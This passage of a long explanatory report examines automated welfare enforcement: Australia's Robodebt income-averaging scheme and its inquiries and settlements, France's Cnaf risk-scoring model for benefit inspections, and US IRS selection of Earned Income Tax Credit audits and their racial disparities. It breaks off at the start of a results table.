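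Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, testified that Golightly told her a few days later that Morrison wanted to go ahead without changing the law. Wilson replied that without a change in the law, the government could not change how it calculated income. On 27 February, Withnell told two Social Services officials that a revised proposal would not use averaging to calculate debts. He then had his staff rewrite the draft for Cabinet. They deleted the sentence explaining that the department would distribute earnings equally over the period of employment. In its place they wrote that the new approach would "not change how income is assessed", and they noted on the checklist that no legislation was required.

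The draft still covered reviews of 866,857 cases, and its predicted savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. The Royal Commission concluded that nobody closely involved could have believed that the proposal had fundamentally changed. Changing the law would also have been difficult, because Parliament would have had to retrospectively alter people's entitlements from years before.

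A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March 2015, less than five weeks after Morrison signed the minute. The May Budget included it in a package called Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments, which the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The package also paid for federal police officers to join a welfare fraud taskforce. Politicians often mentioned the two measures together, although a mismatch in tax data is not evidence of fraud.

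### What the costing assumed

To save A$1.2 billion from 866,857 reviews, Human Services had to recover an average of A$1,384 per review, including reviews that found no debt. The A$1.1 billion in the Cabinet proposal works out at A$1,269. According to an email from a Social Services official, the government completed 803,266 compliance reviews of all kinds in 2013–14, which led to 103,779 debts worth A$356 million. About 13% of those reviews produced a debt, and the average was A$443 per review. Human Services therefore expected about three times as much per review from files its staff had passed over in favour of riskier ones. The comparison is rough, because the 2013–14 reviews included many different checks and some also saved money by reducing future payments.

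In November 2014, department staff tested averaging on cases from 2010–11 and found an overpayment in 94% of them. But the test used averaging to decide whether there had been an overpayment, so it could not show whether averaging was accurate. An honest person who had worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half would have been counted as overpaid. Another internal document recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06%. If the A$1.2 billion included that increase, about A$139 million of it came solely from the change of method.

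Social Services also told Human Services that A$1.2 billion was an upper bound and recommended a lower figure based on how much the government was likely to collect. It warned that the numbers might be too high because the department would need to exclude "false positives".

The government then extended the scheme before anyone had properly evaluated the first stage. It added two more financial years of tax data in late 2015 and another three a year later. The Royal Commission thought officials had assumed that hundreds of thousands of mismatches in every year meant large debts in every year. But many mismatches were not overpayments, and the 20,000 or so files that staff had already reviewed each year had probably yielded most of the recoverable money.

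A target for payment accuracy does not seem to have influenced the design. In the emails and drafts from 2014 and early 2015, officials argued about savings, staff time and the law, and raised accuracy mainly as an objection. In July 2014 a Human Services lawyer was concerned that the debts might be inaccurate, and suggested telling people about a possible debt without stating an amount. Ryman wrote that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". The scheme would also have done little for the accuracy of current payments, since it concerned money people had received up to five years earlier.

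### How averaging created debts

Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above A$150 in that fortnight. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. She then loses her job, has no income for the next 13 fortnights and receives the full benefit, A$6,500 in all. She has followed the rules and owes the government nothing.

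Her employer reports that it paid her A$26,000 in the financial year. Divided over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. At A$1,000 a fortnight, her benefit should have been reduced by half of A$850, or A$425. The calculation is

13 × 0.5 × (26,000/26 − 150) = 13 × 425 = A$5,525.

The scheme would also add a 10% penalty, which the department called a "recovery fee", bringing the demand to A$6,077.50. She would have to return about 93% of the benefits she had received while unemployed.

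If the employer had reported the exact dates of the job, the computer would have spread her earnings over the 13 fortnights in which she worked, and she would have had no debt. But employers did not have to report anything more precise than the financial year. Whitecross's condition would also have protected her, because she had not received benefits for the whole period covered by the tax record.

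Averaging does not always exaggerate a debt. The table compares her with two people who received the full benefit all year and declared no earnings.

| Earnings | Fortnights on benefit | True debt | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$2,000 for 13 fortnights, then nothing | Last 13 | A$0 | A$5,525 |
| A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights | All 26 | A$11,050 | A$11,050 |
| A$300 for 13 fortnights, then nothing | All 26 | A$975 | A$0 |

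Averaging works for the person with steady earnings but misses the third person's debt, because A$300 in half the fortnights averages A$150 a fortnight, which is too little to reduce the benefit. Peter Whiteford, a social security expert at the Australian National University, told ANU Reporter that the assumption that recipients had stable earnings all year was false, and that this was already known. Many people claim benefits because their earnings have fallen or stopped.

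### Making recipients prove their innocence

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer had to find out whether a debt existed. Under the new scheme, the department sent the recipient an income figure from the tax office and asked for an explanation online. If the recipient did not reply, or could not supply details the department accepted, it averaged the income and raised a debt.

It did the same if the person agreed with the figure. Many people logged on, saw the correct employer and total, and confirmed them. The department did not warn them that it would then divide that total over a period that might include months when they had not worked.

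Disputing a debt could be difficult. The department asked for payslips from up to five years earlier, although its website had told recipients to keep them for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some people did not want to ask a former boss for help or reveal that they had been on benefits. The debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the amount.

Many people never saw the first letter, because the department sent it to an old address or to an online account they no longer checked. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department, so it could have predicted that it would average most people's income. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

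In January 2015 Ryman defended the scheme by arguing that the department already averaged earnings when it could not identify an employer or get a useful answer from one. He added that recipients would have a chance to give their fortnightly earnings and would keep their right to a review. One of his colleagues later told the Royal Commission that the department's lawyers had regarded internal reviews and appeals as an effective protection against inaccurate debts. But in the older process, officers tried to get the real figures before averaging, a step Robodebt skipped, and they often had the recipient's agreement. Appeals helped only those who understood that the debt might be wrong and felt able to challenge it.

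The savings depended on automation. The department wanted to process most cases without staff, and left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In September 2016 it began sending 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files it had previously reviewed in a year. It had not properly evaluated the pilots or tested the screens on users. The system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and counted some earnings twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name.

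The automation also limited what staff could do. barnoldlaw (2022) reprints part of a Senate committee's report on the scheme, including the case of a disability pensioner with a brain injury. The department had noted on her record that it should pause debt recovery during her appeal, but its employees could not override the automated process. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary workers to handle enquiries, which used up some of the intended savings.

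### Three more years

By December 2016 the media were reporting many cases of people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom had first learned of the debts from debt collectors. There were also reports that a young man had killed himself. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the human services minister, Alan Tudge, to explain how averaging produced false debts. That month Tudge said on television, "We will find you, we will track you down." The Royal Commission considers that the government should have abandoned the scheme or changed it drastically in early 2017.

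About 81% of Robodebt reviews took place after the scheme's problems had become public. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) counts 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 under the two later versions of the scheme.

The scheme survived partly because oversight bodies did not stop it. In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined whether it was legal. Social Services obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who said averaging was acceptable "as a last resort" but cited no law or court case. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, the department handed over the 2014 opinion and said Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct their income, though the proposal had included that opportunity from the start. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information,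 and ministers cited this report whenever anyone questioned the scheme.

Some members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard benefit appeals, decided that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services disagreed but did not appeal. An appeal would have risked a more authoritative ruling. The department corrected the individual cases and kept averaging other recipients' income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not easily find them. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz told Social Services in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. Social Services never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

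### The court cases and the bill

Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato challenged the legality of income averaging in the Federal Court in 2019. In March, government lawyers advised that averaging had no legal basis in Masterton's case. Human Services responded by recalculating her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser on court cases, confirmed that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income.

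On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone. The same day, current and former recipients began a class action. The government conceded Amato's case later that month. As part of the settlement, the court declared that averaged income was not enough to satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

The government agreed in 2020 to refund everyone who had paid a debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and to cancel the debts of those who had not. The Royal Commission's overview (reprinted by barnoldlaw) puts the refunds at A$746 million for some 381,000 people and the debts written off at A$1.751 billion. The Senate committee's *Accountability and justice* gives slightly different figures of A$1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, with almost A$752 million pursued from 381,000 of them.

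The Royal Commission accepted that some of these people owed money, but the government had no proper evidence of how much. Nobody knows how many of the debts would have been too small to justify the cost of collecting them.

The class action settlement, reached in November 2020, gave people little more than their own money back. In 2022 the government distributed A$112 million in compensation. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* calculates that 54% of recipients got less than A$300 and a quarter got less than A$50.

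The claimants appealed against that settlement after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, according to Chronicle.lu. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland called it the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. Services Australia expects the lawyers to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

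Chronicle.lu puts the total for repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion. That figure appears to include debts the government cancelled before anyone had paid them. The refunds and the two rounds of compensation add up to about A$1.33 billion.

The scheme lost money even before the second settlement. The Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* records the Royal Commission's estimate that the government spent A$971 million on running Robodebt and winding it back. The net cost was A$565 million, so the scheme saved about A$406 million before costs. That is little more than a third of the A$1.1 billion that Cabinet had expected from the first three years of tax data alone. The second settlement added A$475 million, bringing the net loss to more than A$1 billion.

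### The inquiries and the replies

A new Labor government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022, under the former judge Catherine Holmes. Her July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". *Robodebt Royal Commission*, a summary by the financial regulator APRA, quotes her dismay at how far public servants would go "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". In a sealed chapter, she referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission.

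The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first decided not to investigate the six people referred to it. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and an independent delegate reopened the referrals. Investigators questioned all six and 33 other witnesses in private. In March 2026 the commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

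It referred neither for prosecution. Investigators had made their findings on the balance of probabilities, and some of the most important admissions could not be used in a criminal trial. Withnell had testified that he told Social Services the revised proposal would not use averaging. Scott Britton, a Human Services manager who was at the same meeting, said he did not hear this and would have been surprised, because he had always understood averaging to be the essence of the scheme.

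The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct: Morrison, the former Human Services secretary Kathryn Campbell, the department's chief lawyer Annette Musolino, and Catherine Halbert of Social Services. The Royal Commission had been much harsher, finding, for example, that Campbell was knowingly involved in misleading Cabinet and that Morrison had failed to make sure the legal changes went ahead. The anti-corruption investigators only had to decide whether each person's conduct met the legal definition of corruption, so their conclusion does not mean that Morrison or the officials handled the proposal well.

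Morrison argued in his defence that the minute he signed described an unfinished proposal. According to a hearing transcript on the blog North Coast Voices, he told Holmes that he would have expected to see the details if the final version had required legislation, and would probably not have gone ahead with it. This is plausible, since the final version stated that no legislation was needed. But Morrison had been told in February that the law would have to change, and there is no sign that he asked why it no longer did. He also testified that officials had told him averaging was an established practice, which the Royal Commission rejected as untrue. As prime minister, he had apologised for the scheme in June 2020.

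Other former ministers maintained that the government had stopped the scheme when it learned of the problems. The Labor government called this "demonstrably false". The dates support Labor's claim, though it had an obvious political interest in making it. The government kept averaging incomes for almost three years after the public criticism began. Stuart Robert, the minister for government services in 2019, claimed to have acted quickly to end the scheme. Shorten quoted the Royal Commission's finding that Robert had acted less promptly than he claimed and had publicly cited statistics on the accuracy of debts "which he knew could not be right".

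Several of Holmes's recommendations address how the scheme got through the Budget. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law and attach any legal advice. Departments proposing measures against incorrect payments should also give the finance department the data and assumptions behind their savings estimates. For automated decisions, the report recommends a clear way to seek a review, plain-language explanations and publication of the rules the computer follows. If those rules had been published, experts could have spotted the averaging without waiting for a court case.

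The government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle, and the anti-corruption investigators reported that it had since carried out those on the budget process and the Ombudsman. The government rejected Holmes's separate call to end the special protection of Cabinet documents under freedom of information law, so a budget proposal like the one from which Withnell's staff removed mention of averaging can still be kept secret.

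## France's family benefits fund and its scoring of claimants

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf) oversees 101 local funds that pay French households child benefits, housing aid and minimum income. Since 2010 it has used a statistical model to score households and help inspectors choose whose files to check. Cnaf's targets are in a published contract with the French state, whereas Australian officials worked out their savings estimate in internal emails. Anyone can therefore compare Cnaf's targets with what the model predicts.

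### The contract and its targets

Ministers and Cnaf's leaders signed the current contract in July 2023. The state provides a budget for 2023 to 2027, and Cnaf commits to 55 indicators, most with a target for every year. Many, such as the number of nursery places, don't concern payment errors. The table lists those that do, plus an indicator that counts attempts to reach people who may be missing out on benefits.

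| Indicator | 2023 | 2025 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in claimants' information, uncorrected after 24 months (share of benefits) | 7.4% | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| The same, after 9 months | 9.5% | 8.0% | 6.7% |
| Errors by the funds' own staff (share of benefits) | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Losses from fraud or misconduct | €375m | €430m | €480m |
| Share of fraudulent overpayments recovered (excluding minimum income) | 76% | 78% | 80% |
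| Share of other overpayments recovered | 88% | 89% | 90% |
| Contacts with people who may be missing out on benefits | 25,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 |

The 24-month and 9-month error rates include underpayments as well as overpayments, so the funds can lower them by paying claimants money they are owed. The fraud figure is an expected yield, which rises by 28% in four years. Cnaf measures only the fraud it detects, so preventing fraud does not raise this figure. The contract commits Cnaf to finding a way to value prevented fraud.

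These targets may conflict. The state has begun filling in claimants' income declarations with figures from employers and social security bodies. This should prevent many errors and lower the error rates, but it may also leave inspectors with less to find while the fraud target keeps rising.

Cnaf passes the indicators down to each local fund through a separate contract and also uses them in the staff profit-sharing scheme. The profit-sharing clause covers the indicators in general, so it does not show that staff earn more for finding fraud.

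### Three years without certified accounts

The Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, decides each year whether to certify the fund's accounts. The accounts should show what the fund owed claimants, so incorrect payments make them inaccurate. According to a report by the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, errors uncorrected after 24 months rose from 4.2% of benefits in the 2018 accounts to 7.1%, or €5.8 billion, in the 2022 accounts.

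The court refused to certify the 2022 accounts. Its representatives told members of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, that errors still uncorrected after nine months came to almost a quarter of spending on the *prime d'activité*, a top-up for low-paid workers. The share was about a sixth for the minimum income (RSA) and an eighth for housing aid.

The court said it could not certify the accounts for 2023 and 2024. This is milder than a refusal, because the court does not assert that the accounts are wrong. It carries no fine, but the Senate cited the lack of certification as one reason for rejecting the bills to approve the social security accounts.

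In May 2026 the Cour des comptes certified the 2025 accounts with reservations, although the 24-month error rate had risen to 8.8%. That was well above the contract's targets of 6.8% for 2024 and 6.2% for 2025. In its *Certification des comptes du régime général de sécurité sociale et du CPSTI* (2026), the court cites the new pre-filled declarations, which had made income figures more reliable for two of the riskiest benefits.

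The measured rate did not yet reflect pre-filled declarations, because Cnaf bases it on benefits paid between October and March, and most of the country did not get the declarations until March 2025. At the court's request, Cnaf estimated that they would lower the rate from 8.8% to 6.8% and save €1.1 billion in a full year. The court therefore relied partly on an estimate by the body it was auditing. The adjusted rate still missed the 2025 target.

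According to the Sénat, the court blamed the lack of any other improvement mainly on a drop in home and other on-site inspections, which the court considers the most effective kind. These inspections fell by 46% between 2019 and 2024 and by another 9% in 2025. Cnaf therefore has a strong reason to focus its remaining inspections on households where it expects to find large errors.

### From past inspections to a monthly score

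To build the model, Cnaf's statisticians take files that inspectors have already examined in depth and record which ones contained a certain kind of error. They then estimate how strongly each characteristic of a household is associated with that error. According to a parliamentary question in the Assemblée nationale, the formula used before 2026 gave each characteristic a coefficient between −0.81 and +0.89, added these up and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1.

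The model scores every household each month. It also uses data about claimants' partners and children, as pointed out in the legal challenge published by ANAS, an association of social workers.

The model predicts a narrow outcome, which Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) defines as overpayments totalling at least €600 and lasting at least six months. Underpayments do not count. The six-month minimum is meant to exclude overpayments that would have been corrected without an inspection. Cnaf adopted this definition for the model it built in 2018 and kept it in the 2026 replacement.

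Because the threshold is in euros, households that receive large benefits are more likely to meet the definition. Suppose one household receives €1,500 a month and the fund overpays it by 7%, or €105. After six months the overpayment is €630, enough to meet the definition. Another household receives €150 a month, half of it in error. Its overpayment is €450 after six months and does not reach the €600 threshold until the eighth. The model would learn to find the first household rather than the second, even though the first household's payments are far more accurate. Cnaf acknowledges that higher benefits automatically raise the risk of meeting the definition.

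Inspectors receive a list of households ranked from highest score to lowest. They also consider other information and plan their visits to reduce travel. An inspector may ask for documents or visit the household. The local funds together have about 700 sworn inspectors who can carry out the more intrusive on-site checks.

### What critics found in the source code

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, obtained versions of the source code in 2023. The newspaper Le Monde used freedom of information law to obtain the code of three models that Cnaf had used between 2010 and 2023, and worked with the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports to test which kinds of people the models were more likely to flag. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*, the system consistently targeted people in the most precarious situations and made it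 almost impossible for inspectors to investigate better-off claimants.

Amnesty International's *France* (2024) lists disabled people, lone parents (mostly women) and people living in poverty among those the system treats with suspicion. Lighthouse Reports' *France's Digital Inquisition* describes Juliette, a single mother whose family gave her money in 2022 to visit her critically ill father. A few months after he died, an investigator came to her door. She did not know that an algorithm had flagged her. The fund decided that she owed thousands of euros, which it would deduct from her monthly benefits.

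Poor households can have a higher average score even if the predictions are accurate. In the random sample behind the 2026 model, 26% of households with some income, but less than 0.4 times the minimum wage, had a large overpayment, compared with 4% of those earning at least twice the minimum wage. Low earners tend to receive benefits that depend on income and require frequent declarations, so they have more chances to make a costly mistake.

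An accurate prediction can still burden people unfairly. Many errors come from rules that Cnaf itself calls complex, and claimants who struggle with those rules also face more inspections. Households with no income had large overpayments in only 15% of cases, less often than those with a little income. Cnaf says this is because they have less to get wrong.

### Is it looking for errors or fraud?

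Cnaf maintains that almost all its checks, including those that rely on the score, are meant to find errors rather than fraud. The definition of the outcome supports this, because a €600 overpayment counts whether or not the claimant intended it. Inspectors classified only 7% of the scored cases they checked in 2024 as fraud.

Those cases still made up 26% of all the fraud the funds detected, second only to the 30% found by a specialist national unit. The score therefore contributes to the contract's fraud target even though it does not predict fraud. It also does not predict errors in general, since a household that the fund has underpaid by thousands of euros counts as having no error.

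Cnaf also points out that its checks identify money owed to claimants. In 2024 they identified €1.68 billion in overpayments and underpayments. A quarter of this, about €420 million, was owed to claimants, and about €1.26 billion was owed by them. But these figures cover all 31.5 million checks, 92% of which were automatic corrections using data from other organisations. They do not show how much inspectors found was owed to claimants in the cases selected by the score.

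The checks appear to miss a lot of underpayments. The government estimates, according to the Sénat, that underpayments equal to 1.6% of the benefits paid in 2024 were still uncorrected after 24 months. On roughly €80 billion of benefits, this would be about €1.3 billion, three times the underpayments that the checks found in a year.

Cnaf says it leaves underpayments out of the model because overpayments are more common and because only 10% of underpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 60% of overpayments. Applied to the government's estimate, in which uncorrected overpayments came to 6.8% of benefits, these percentages would imply original overpayments of about 11% and underpayments of 16%. The percentages come from earlier samples and may count cases instead of euros, but as they stand they do not support the claim that overpayments are more common.

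The design suits the contract's fraud and recovery targets better than its error targets, which also include underpayments. This fit is only indirect evidence that the targets shaped the model. Cnaf began scoring claimants 13 years before the current contract, and its definition of the outcome dates from 2018. An agency that cared only about the error rate might also start with overpayments, since they make up most of what remains uncorrected. Still, when Cnaf rebuilt the model under the current contract, it considered other definitions and kept this one.

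### How much staff decide

A high score leads to a debt only if an inspector chooses the household, examines the file and finds an overpayment. Michigan's software, by contrast, could impose a fraud penalty without anyone reading the case. In France, a false positive may therefore lead only to an unnecessary inspection, although that can itself be distressing.

Cnaf reports that its inspectors used the score to select 166,000 checks in 2024, less than 1% of the total. That percentage is small mainly because the total includes about 29 million automatic corrections. The score accounted for about 6% of the checks staff carried out and 46% of the 91,000 on-site inspections. The on-site share may be higher, because Cnaf also reports that a third of the scored checks took place on site, which would be about 55,000, or 61% of on-site inspections.

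La Quadrature du Net's *Family Branch of the French Welfare System*, which is critical of the algorithm, attributes the vast majority of on-site inspections to it, citing a book by Vincent Dubois. Cnaf's former director said in June 2022 that data mining had become the main source of files for checking, according to a question in the Assemblée nationale. The score may have mattered more in earlier years, but Cnaf's figures for 2024 do not support the claim of a "vast majority".

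### The 2026 model

Cnaf introduced a new model in January 2026. The old one relied on data from October 2015 to March 2017, before major changes to several benefits. Statisticians built the new one using 12,000 files from October 2021 to March 2023. Inspectors had found large overpayments in 18% of them.

Cnaf drew these files at random from all claimants, so its formula could not learn from officials' earlier choices about whom to check, as the Dutch risk model could. Cnaf will also keep the formula fixed for several years, so new inspections cannot influence it during that time.

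The statisticians excluded nationality, sex and address from the model, along with records of previous checks and of claimants' contacts with the fund. They were willing to use data on disability benefits but left it out because it did not improve the predictions enough. Excluding a characteristic does not guarantee equal treatment, because other information may be closely related to it. Cnaf examined which groups were over-represented among the highest scores and concluded that the model's criteria were justified. Its public description gives no figures from that analysis.

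The model uses logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ

P is the probability of a large overpayment, each x is a characteristic of the household, and each b is its coefficient. If everything else stays the same, a characteristic multiplies the odds of a large overpayment by e^b, the odds ratio.

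There are two formulas, one for benefits paid before pre-filled declarations and one for benefits paid afterwards. The table gives some of their odds ratios and the share of households in each situation that had a large overpayment.

| Household's situation | Odds ratio before | Odds ratio after | Large overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than €250 a month in *prime d'activité* | 2.7 | 2.6 | 42% |
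| More than €1,400 a month in total benefits | 1.9 | 2.9 | 33% |
| More than €560 a month in RSA | 1.8 | Not used | 37% |
| Child over 19 at home | 1.5 | 2.1 | 32% |
| At least two changes in RSA entitlement in 24 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 37% |
| Income at least twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4% |
| File managed by a guardian | 0.3 | 0.3 | 6% |

For example, a household with an 18% chance of a large overpayment has odds of 0.18/0.82, or 0.22. An odds ratio of 2.7 raises the odds to 0.59 and the probability to 37%. An odds ratio of 0.5 lowers the probability to 10%. Several characteristics together can move a household far up the list, even if none of them suggests dishonesty.

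The new formula also raises the score of some people who correct their declarations. If a claimant lowers the pre-filled income by more than €150 a month on average in at least two quarterly declarations, and a specialist team has not checked the changes, the formula multiplies the odds by 2.9. According to the minutes of Cnaf's ethics committee, such corrections are rare and usually mistaken. In the sample, 48% of households in the equivalent situation had a large overpayment. But a claimant whose employer has reported too much income must correct the form to receive the right benefit.

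Inspectors can look back two years, so Cnaf combines the two formulas according to how many months each covers. From March 2027, the newer formula will cover the full two years in most of France. Cnaf plans to compare the model's results with those of a random selection and of a simple rule that picks the households receiving the most money. If the simple rule finds almost as many overpayments as the model, there will be much less reason to score everyone. Changing what the model predicts could matter more than changing its variables, as research on US tax audits shows.

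### The challenge before the Conseil d'État

In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net, Amnesty International France and 13 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn Cnaf's refusal to abandon the scoring system. Cnaf had never answered their request to abandon it, and under French law that silence counted as a refusal on 16 September.

Ten more organisations joined the case in January 2026. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF’s discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that in December the challengers had given the court an internal Cnaf study from 2025 which, by their account, recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects. On 15 January, Cnaf published the source code of its current model, having previously refused to release the code of a model still in use.

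The challengers want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose ruling would apply throughout the EU. They expected a public hearing in spring 2026, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF*.

Their February brief (La Quadrature du Net, 2026) argues that the system is disproportionate and discriminates both directly and indirectly. Cnaf accepts that the model uses claimants' economic circumstances, a protected characteristic under French discrimination law, but considers this necessary because many benefits depend on income. The law allows such differences in treatment if they serve a legitimate aim by necessary and appropriate means. The Conseil d'État therefore has to consider both whether the score predicts errors and whether Cnaf could find enough of them less intrusively.

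The brief also relies on Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Cnaf responds that inspectors make the decisions. The strength of this argument depends partly on how often inspectors depart from the ranked list. Cnaf plans to measure this for the new model by tracking how many households at each risk level remain unchecked after several months.

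## US tax-credit audits and the choice of what to predict

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, audits workers who claim a credit for low earners more than four times as often as other taxpayers. The software that selects most of them looks for one kind of error, as Cnaf's model does in France. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses confidential tax records to simulate what would happen if the IRS looked for a different kind. The paper, first circulated in January 2023 and later published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics, measures how this choice changes how much money an agency finds and whom it investigates.

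### The credit and its error rate

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) supplements the earnings of low- and middle-income workers. It is refundable, so if the credit exceeds the tax a person owes, the IRS pays them the difference. About 31 million households receive the credit, which costs $64 billion a year. In 2014, the year most of the research covers, the maximum was $496 for a worker without children and $6,143 for one with at least three.

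A worker who claims a child must be the child's parent, grandparent, aunt or other specified relative, and must have lived with the child for more than half the year. If two people could claim the same child, tie-breaker rules decide who may. Many observers blame these rules for the credit's high improper payment rate, which was around 25% for years before rising to almost a third in fiscal 2025. FOX 9's *Federal government made $186B in improper payments last fiscal year* puts the credit's improper payments for 2025 at $21 billion.

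The Treasury's inspector general found that the department had broken the improper-payment law in fiscal 2025, partly because the EITC and three other credits exceeded the 10% ceiling. The department replies in *Department of the Treasury*, its entry on the government's payment accuracy website, that overclaimed credits are beyond the IRS's control under current law.

The improper payment rate covers only a small part of what taxpayers get wrong. According to *Federal Improper Payments Total $186 Billion in FY2025*, from the budget research group CRFB, the federal estimates omit most of the tax gap, the difference between the taxes people owe and what they pay on time. The IRS put that gap at roughly $600 billion for 2022. If a self-employed builder hides $50,000 of income and so appears to qualify for the EITC, the credit counts as an improper payment, but the income tax the builder avoided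 does not.

### Audits by post

In 2014 the IRS conducted 94% of its EITC audits by mail. An examiner writes to ask for evidence, such as proof that a child lived with the claimant. If the IRS receives no answer by the deadline, it generally denies the credit. About two-thirds of these audits take place before the IRS has paid the refund, so the claimant has to wait for the money.

A programme called the Dependent Database selected about three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited that year. It combines fixed rules with risk scores, based on the tax return and other records such as birth certificates and child custody decisions. No examiner reviews the selection. The IRS does not use race as an input.

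Postal audits do well on two measures of efficiency, the cost per case and the share of audits that end with no change to the return. An EITC audit costs the IRS about $23 in examiners' time if the claimant has no substantial business income, compared with $370 if the claimant does. Audits cost least when the claimant never replies, and the refused credit counts as a change to the return even if the claimant was entitled to it. Elzayn and colleagues warn that claimants who don't reply are not necessarily ineligible, and that non-response is more common among Black taxpayers.

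Daniel Ho, who led the research at Stanford, told CNN that the IRS seemed to focus on "lower dollar, higher certainty claims", according to KTVZ, a local broadcaster.

### Estimating race from names and neighbourhoods

The researchers had data on about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. They also had the results of 71,878 audits from 2010 to 2014 in which examiners checked randomly chosen returns almost line by line. These random audits matter because ordinary audits reveal errors only among people the IRS already suspected.

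The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each person was Black from their first name f, surname s and neighbourhood g:

P(Black | f, s, g) = P(f | Black) P(s | Black) P(g | Black) P(Black) / Σ P(f | r) P(s | r) P(g | r) P(r)

The sum in the denominator covers two groups r, Black and non-Black. The formula assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race. This is probably false, but the researchers got similar results with methods that relax or avoid the assumption.

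They then calculated audit rates in two ways. A weighted average counts someone with an 80% probability of being Black as 80% of a Black taxpayer and 20% of a non-Black one. A regression line measures how much the audit rate rises as that probability rises.

Suppose there are two equally large groups of taxpayers, one 80% Black and the other 20% Black, and the IRS audits 3% of Black taxpayers and 1% of the rest in both. The groups' overall audit rates are 2.6% and 1.4%. The weighted average gives 2.36% for Black taxpayers and 1.64% for others, a gap of only 0.72 percentage points, because it applies each group's overall rate to both races in that group. The regression line gives the correct gap of (2.6 − 1.4)/(0.8 − 0.2), or 2 points. But if the IRS also audited everyone in the first group more often because incomes there were low, the regression estimate would include that difference and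 overstate the racial gap.

If both biases run in these directions, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The researchers checked the directions by matching about 2.5 million tax records to North Carolina voter registrations, which include voters' self-reported race. The biases ran in the expected directions for taxpayers as a whole and for EITC claimants.

The weighted average implies that the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a ratio of 2.9. The regression line implies 1.71% and 0.36%, a ratio of 4.7. The pattern was similar in four other years between 2010 and 2018.

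Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, but in the researchers' preferred calculation this accounts for only about a fifth of the racial gap in audit rates. About 70% comes from differences among EITC claimants, where the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. Under other ways of dividing up the gap, the share from differences among claimants ranges from 32% to 83%. The gap was especially large among single men claiming dependents. According to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023), the IRS audited 7.73% of Black men in this group and 3.46% of the others.

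Nor did Black claimants simply owe more. Among claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax, the IRS still audited Black taxpayers more often.

### Overclaimed credits or all unpaid tax

To find out why, the researchers treated the EITC claimants in the random audits as the whole population and selected 1.45% of them, the IRS's audit rate for such returns. They ranked the returns either by overclaimed credits alone (the EITC and two others, for children and for education) or by all underreported tax, including tax on hidden income.

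They ran two versions for each objective. One used a machine-learning model's predictions, based largely on information available to the IRS, and the other used the true amounts from the random audits, as if the IRS knew every error in advance. The table gives the results, using the weighted average for race.

| Returns ranked by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Underreported tax found | Examiners' time |
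|---|---|---|---|---|
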